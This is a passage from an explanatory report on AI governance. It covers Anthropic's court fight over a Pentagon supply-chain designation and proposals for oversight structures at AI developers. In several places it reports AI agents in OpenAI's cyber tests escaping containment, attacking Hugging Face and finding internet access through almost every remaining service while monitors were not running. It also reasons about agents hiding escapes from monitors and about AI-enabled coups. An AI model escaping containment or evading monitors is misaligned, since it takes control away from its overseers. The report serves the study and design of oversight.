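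| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted, on the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to warn Anthropic first | Breached its constitutional rights | Harmless error |
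| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The California court accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. It also held that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its position openly. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

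FASCSA covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product in a way that affects how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task, even with "noble intentions", according to RedState. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority also pointed to two incidents. In the first, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. In the second, Anthropic asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. The California judge had apparently considered the same incidents and given them little weight. The agency in the first incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to solve the problem.

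Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also requires malice. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The words "any person" support the majority's reading, but that reading is hard to limit. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so under this reading they all manipulate their products, and the secretary can choose which to exclude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

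The majority's reasoning also fits awkwardly with what the two sides had been negotiating. They disagreed over contract terms, and Anthropic could have ended that disagreement by signing, but signing would not have changed how Claude was trained. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. The judge took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have saved the company. If so, meeting the department's demand could not have settled its stated fear.

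On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's reason was that the circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

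Both rulings stand for now, so the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under FASCSA, while the California injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and related actions by other agencies. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, defence contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

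### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo that the California court describes, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge of its terms. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity.

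A safety layer that the supplier runs could do more than Anthropic's limits did, because software can block a use that a contract only forbids. Its effect depends on what the supplier is allowed to block. Hegseth's January order applied to every contract for AI services, so OpenAI's agreement presumably permits all lawful uses unless the department made an exception. A safeguard that blocks only unlawful uses would help enforce the law but would not add a limit of OpenAI's own.

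It is not known whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has an approval right over safety matters, reviewed the agreement. A review would have mattered most before OpenAI signed. Halting a model's release is a poor substitute, because the department could use a model the committee had already approved for everyone else.

### Buyer, regulator and sovereign

A government can deal with an AI developer as a buyer, a regulator or a sovereign. As a buyer, it decides what it wants and looks for another supplier if the developer refuses. As a regulator, it makes general rules for all developers, using authority granted by a legislature. In an emergency, it may act as a sovereign and compel a company to supply something or exclude it as a supplier, using powers Congress has granted for that purpose.

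The California court explained that judges give the government more leeway to react to what contractors say when it uses its contractual power, for example by ending a contract, than when it uses its sovereign power. The judge treated the measures against Anthropic as uses of sovereign power because the government had barred the company from all federal work and told other businesses to shun it.

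The sums involved support that view. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Anthropic feared that the measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone, at least ten times as much. A company that stands to lose only the contract can decide whether the sale is worth the terms, but the threat of a much larger loss makes the buyer's terms work more like a law.

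The emergency argument influenced the D.C. Circuit. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on, because it did not want to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Courts are right to be careful, since a judge can't easily tell how much a delay would endanger soldiers. But the government did not behave as if Claude were an urgent danger. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. Replacing software safely may take six months, but that does not explain the email or the reported use of Mythos.

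Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. Doing so would at least have been consistent with his view that the military needed Claude, and the government would have had to argue openly that it may compel a company to drop its limits.

### Who should decide?

The department's best argument is democratic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the people. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it adds that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if it intends no sabotage. Amodei is not an elected official, and an army that has built its systems around one model can't replace it during a battle.

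But a supplier that declines to sell for a certain use does not decide whether the government may pursue that use. The department could buy from someone else, and Hegseth himself said it had many other suppliers. His argument would be stronger if every capable developer kept the same limits, because their refusals together would amount to a veto. It would also be stronger if Anthropic could interfere after the sale by switching Claude off during an operation it disliked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government first claimed Anthropic could do this, then dropped the claim. Anthropic's limits fell between refusing to sell and controlling use. The department knew the terms before it bought, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The proposed phone calls would have moved the arrangement closer to controlling use.

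"Lawful" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. A use of a technology can be lawful simply because no legislature has considered it, as Amodei argued about surveillance. An elected government can rightly answer that filling such gaps is the legislature's job and not a company's. But until Congress acts, the "all lawful uses" clause leaves the decision to the department that wants to use the technology.

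Anthropic argued partly from its purpose, saying that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A public benefit corporation may turn down revenue for such a reason, but the law did not require Anthropic to do so, and a court would almost certainly have accepted the opposite decision too. A company also writes its own purpose, and another supplier might cite its values to withdraw from a war that voters support.

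Anthropic's claim to expertise is more persuasive for its limit on targeting than for its limit on surveillance. The company knows how often Claude makes mistakes, so any buyer should respect its judgement that the model isn't ready to choose human targets. But how much surveillance Americans should accept is a political question, on which the company has no special authority. It did give one technical reason for the surveillance limit, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better testing could in principle remove that problem, but Anthropic's main objection would remain.

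Other technology companies worry more about the method than about either limit. Hegseth used one memorandum to set a rule for the whole industry that Congress had never debated. Trade associations argue in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) that the department skipped the process required before effectively barring a company from government work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now use a tool associated with hostile suppliers against domestic ones whose restrictions get in its way. A federal contract can even displace legislation such as California's SB 53.

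The government can reply that every large buyer sets standard terms, and that Congress passed FASCSA and can amend it. People who want safer AI should also be slow to condemn the use of purchasing power, because a government could also use it to refuse models that outside evaluators had not tested. The objection is to penalties that go beyond the purchase. If the department had only cancelled its contract, it would have kept full control of its own operations, and Anthropic would have lost only the revenue from that contract.

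## Which other institutional designs have been proposed?

Some proposals would change who oversees an AI developer. Others would attach conditions to particular decisions, such as continuing a training run. The AI laboratory DeepMind and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's have already tried to protect a mission from a corporate owner, and neither got what it wanted.

### Two companies that sought protection from their owners

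After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. One idea was a structure that nonprofits use. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks.

Independence might have kept commercial deadlines out of DeepMind's safety decisions, but Google would have had to keep paying for research it could no longer direct. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived £1.1 billion of its debts. When DeepMind asked for independence, it had already sold itself to Google and relied on Google's money. Google's refusal shows how hard it is to win independence after a sale, but we can't tell from it whether the structure would have worked.

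Ben & Jerry's secured written terms for its governance before Unilever bought it in 2000. As Fried and Reiter explain, Unilever filled two of the 11 seats on Ben & Jerry's board. Independent directors held the other nine, chose their own successors and could be dismissed only by one another. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board oversaw the social mission and the brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

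For about twenty years, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. The arrangement broke down in 2021 over the Israeli licence. A licence is both a commercial contract and a use of the brand, so each side could claim the right to decide. OpenAI could face the same kind of argument because it has not defined "safety and security" decisions.

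The formal powers of Ben & Jerry's independent board did not give it control of the staff, the money or the rules. When the board announced that the licence would end, the chief executive had a sentence added, against the board's wishes, promising that the ice cream would stay in Israel. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, complaining that the trustees had resisted basic oversight. Later that year Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including past service, which disqualified the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

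The directors' lawsuit against Unilever, which began in 2024, now covers Magnum too. Magnum replied that its changes follow the merger agreement and that it will continue to fund the foundation, Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the suit, but several claims about corporate control survived, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman, in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (2026), that the company had added the directors improperly, which the company denies.

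Fried and Reiter blame guardians who answered to nobody. Their paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, describes the opposite problem, in which nothing stops a parent company from mistreating a subsidiary with a social purpose. Events since late 2025 support the article. Once the owner was willing to rewrite the bylaws, every independent director left within weeks, though the former directors dispute its right to do so.

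Unlike both precedents, Anthropic's trust could be ended by a large enough majority of stockholders, at least under the rules before the company's listing. Even so, Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that needing the agreement of the trust or its directors could slow decisions in a fast-moving business. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both raised concerns about Sam Altman with OpenAI's board, later founded AI companies, and neither gave guardians this kind of power.

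### A controlling board with no shared directors

OpenAI's nonprofit shares most of its directors with the company it controls. A stricter design would ban shared directors and give the controlling board its own staff, lawyers and budget. The board could then discuss test results with its own analysts and get independent legal advice before overruling the company.

The Not For Private Gain campaign has asked for parts of this. The campaigners want the nonprofit to appoint an independent chief executive who understands safety oversight as well as grantmaking. They also want OpenAI to disclose how much money and how many staff support the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. They have asked for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, but a ban on shared directors would go further.

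The nonprofit could afford a separate board with its own staff. One ten-thousandth of its roughly $200 billion stake is $20 million, enough to pay 40 analysts and lawyers $500,000 each for a year. The bigger drawback is that separate directors would know less about the business. The company could mitigate this by letting them attend its board meetings and read the board papers, as the SSC's chair is already allowed to do. The two boards would probably disagree openly more often, but a board that never disagrees with management provides little oversight.

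The experience of Ben & Jerry's also suggests that a company's managers should not be able to cut off the controlling board's budget, and that the company should not be able to change that board's rules on its own.

Mission-driven bodies control several large businesses, but Fried and Reiter find few close parallels to AI developers. Bosch and Patagonia have such owners but no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but the missions of the trust and the foundation that control them fit well with making a profit. None of these companies shows that a separate board could hold back a product worth billions of dollars.

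### Auditors who report to the board

Even a well-staffed board needs to know whether employees follow the company's rules. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that developers should have internal auditors who report to the board. The auditors would check whether the company's risk management works, and could also be a point of contact for whistleblowers. Internal audit is already familiar to large companies, since the New York Stock Exchange requires it of the companies it lists.

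In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*, Schuett applies a model that banks commonly use, in which internal audit is one of three layers. For a test of an AI model's hacking abilities, the layers might work like this:

- Research staff run the test and are responsible for keeping the agents contained.
- Risk and security specialists advise the researchers, set monitoring rules and challenge weak plans.
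- Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests involved in the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could have found this gap beforehand by comparing a list of the company's cyber tests with a list of the work its monitors covered, without having to predict how an agent might escape.

Unlike embedded evaluators, internal auditors don't have to negotiate for access, but the company pays their salaries and decides their promotions. At OpenAI they could report to the company's audit and risk committee or to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC seems the better choice for safety work because it can halt a release. The auditors would also need to understand AI research, and people who do can usually earn more by building models.

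The model's record in banking is mixed. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards found that the division between the three layers had become unclear, and that staff who brought in revenue had more status than the staff meant to check them. An AI developer could easily have the same problem if its most admired researchers want to launch an AI model and the auditors want to delay it.

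### A written case before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. OpenAI described full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, as an "aspirational north star", so it proposed starting with something less rigorous.

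A case for continuing a training run might have four steps:

1. The developer makes a claim, for example that the next four weeks of training will not lead to an attack on anyone else's computers.
2. It divides the claim into parts. The agents can't reach the internet, monitors would notice if they did, and staff would stop them in time.
3. It gives evidence for each part, such as the results of attempts to break out.
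4. Someone who did not write the case looks for gaps and decides whether the run may continue.

The argument connecting the evidence matters as much as the evidence itself. Suppose agents have a 1 per cent chance of escaping and monitors have a 10 per cent chance of missing an escape. If these failures are unrelated, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.1 per cent. But agents clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitors would therefore miss half of all escapes, the chance rises to 0.5 per cent. A checklist that examined each safeguard separately would not reveal this link between the failures.

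OpenAI's tests show why the evidence has to be recent. After the Hugging Face attack, the company reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found ways to get limited internet access through almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If OpenAI had written a safety case before those tests, it might have claimed in good faith that the agents could not reach the internet.

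*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on the long history of safety cases in dangerous industries to reconsider how AI developers should write them. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But writing one can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

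AI developers face a further difficulty because each new model may have unexpected abilities. When Anthropic published sketches of safety cases, it wrote that a full one should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe and could be hundreds of pages long. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warns that the methods are at an early stage and that developers and regulators still need to build the capacity to review safety cases. A forum post, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, objected that the companies had not clearly committed to making rigorous ones.

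OpenAI has since partly addressed that objection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its release. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the SSC oversees them. That wording does not make clear whether anyone outside management has to agree before training continues.

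In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks OpenAI's plan would be a great improvement on current practice if the company fully implemented it, though perhaps not enough. This seems right. A written case makes staff state what they are relying on, so a later investigator can see which assumption failed and who accepted it. But if managers both write and approve the case, they can accept a weak one when a launch is due.

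### Stops fixed in advance

A preset trigger halts work when a specified event occurs, and work resumes only if a named body gives permission. If that body does nothing, work stays stopped, whereas under an ordinary veto it would continue.

Such a rule could have changed what happened at OpenAI in 2026. If any unauthorised internet access had stopped all work in the affected environment until the SSC agreed to restart it, the access that a team noticed in May would have stopped the training run, and nobody could have resumed the cyber tests on 7 July without the SSC's consent.

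OpenAI has adopted parts of this design. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes one part, the 30-minute limit for clearing an alert. In August, OpenAI also kept many training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to systems that met a stricter security standard, starting with safety research. Both measures make stopping more automatic, but neither requires an outside body's permission to restart.

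OpenAI's leaders have also proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before making its models more capable. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. It has not specified the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass it, so the proposal can't yet stop any developer. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could fill in these details, but its founders would be the same companies it would restrain.

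Other industries use automatic stops. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges suspend trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent, and nuclear reactors shut down when certain measurements pass set limits. Engineers know which temperatures are unsafe for a reactor, but nobody knows what score on a general measure of ability, such as perplexity, makes a model dangerous. A trigger based on an event, such as an agent gaining access to the internet, is therefore easier to defend.

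Triggers also have drawbacks. False alarms waste expensive computing time, and staff who dislike them may stop looking for the events that set them off. A body that has to renew permission every month may also start approving requests out of habit. It would be better to require its consent only after serious events, so that it gives each request proper attention.

### Approval for use inside the company

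Most of these designs are meant to stop a model from doing something its developer didn't want. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider instead the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting this needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but advanced AI might do much of the same work without refusing. A perfectly obedient model could therefore be very dangerous in the hands of its developer's own executives.

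One proposal is to require several people to approve sensitive internal uses of the most capable models, and to log what the models do. Staff might use the ordinary version of a model freely but need approval from two separate departments to use a version without the usual restrictions. Someone outside management, such as the SSC or Anthropic's trustees, could have the logs checked.

OpenAI's existing checks mostly address misbehavior by the models themselves. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider use of Astra inside the company. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. These measures can detect a misbehaving model, but they would not necessarily stop an executive from giving a well-behaved model an improper order.

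A second approver helps only if they are independent of the first. Suppose each approver would wrongly accept one improper request in five. Two independent approvers would both accept only one in 25. But if the second works for the first and always agrees, the rate remains one in five. Software also has to enforce the approval rule, or someone can bypass it, as xAI said happened with Grok's instructions.

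Armed forces use two-person rules for nuclear weapons, and banks use them for large payments. In both cases the sensitive act is easy to identify. An AI developer's staff, however, may make thousands of requests a day, and a harmful project could consist of many requests that look harmless on their own. Requiring approval for each request would halt research, so a two-person rule would have to cover access to an unrestricted model or a large amount of computing power, with other activity logged but not approved in advance.

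### The designs compared

In the table, "should" marks a condition that a design needs in order to work but that no AI developer is known to have adopted.

| Design | Who decides | What they observe | Who can override | How the rule can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's independence | A legally separate DeepMind | Its own research | Never settled | Never settled |
| Ben & Jerry's board | Independent directors, on mission and brand | Uses of the brand and the company's social work | Courts; in practice, the owner | The owner changed the bylaws; former directors dispute its right to |
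| Separate controlling board | Directors with no seat at the company | Company papers and its own analysts' work | Courts, on legal grounds | Should need the controlling board's consent |
| Internal audit | The board, on the auditors' advice | Whether staff follow the rules and the controls work | The board | By the board |
| Three lines of defence | Managers, after challenge from specialists | Risks, controls and audit findings | Chief executive; the board | By management, with the board's approval |
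| Safety case | A reviewer; at OpenAI, apparently management | A written argument and its evidence | The SSC, if its powers cover training | By OpenAI alone, at present |
| Preset trigger | The rule stops work; a named body restarts it | A specified event or measurement | Should be only the named body | Should need the same body's consent |
| Multi-person approval | Two or more independent people | Requests for access and logs of use | Should be nobody acting alone | Should need consent from outside management |

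Other industries have long used internal audit, the three lines of defence, safety cases, automatic stops and two-person approval, though with some serious failures. The evidence on mission boards comes from a few companies. The arguments for a fully separate board at an AI developer, and for making a restart depend on an outside body's permission, rest mostly on reasoning about incentives. Nobody has tested whether two-person approval would prevent insiders from seizing power with AI.

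Experience from other industries probably applies best to internal audit. An auditor can check whether the monitors were on or whether the right person approved a restart, much as one would at a bank. Safety cases and triggers based on a model's abilities require someone to predict what a new model will do, which no other industry has had to do.
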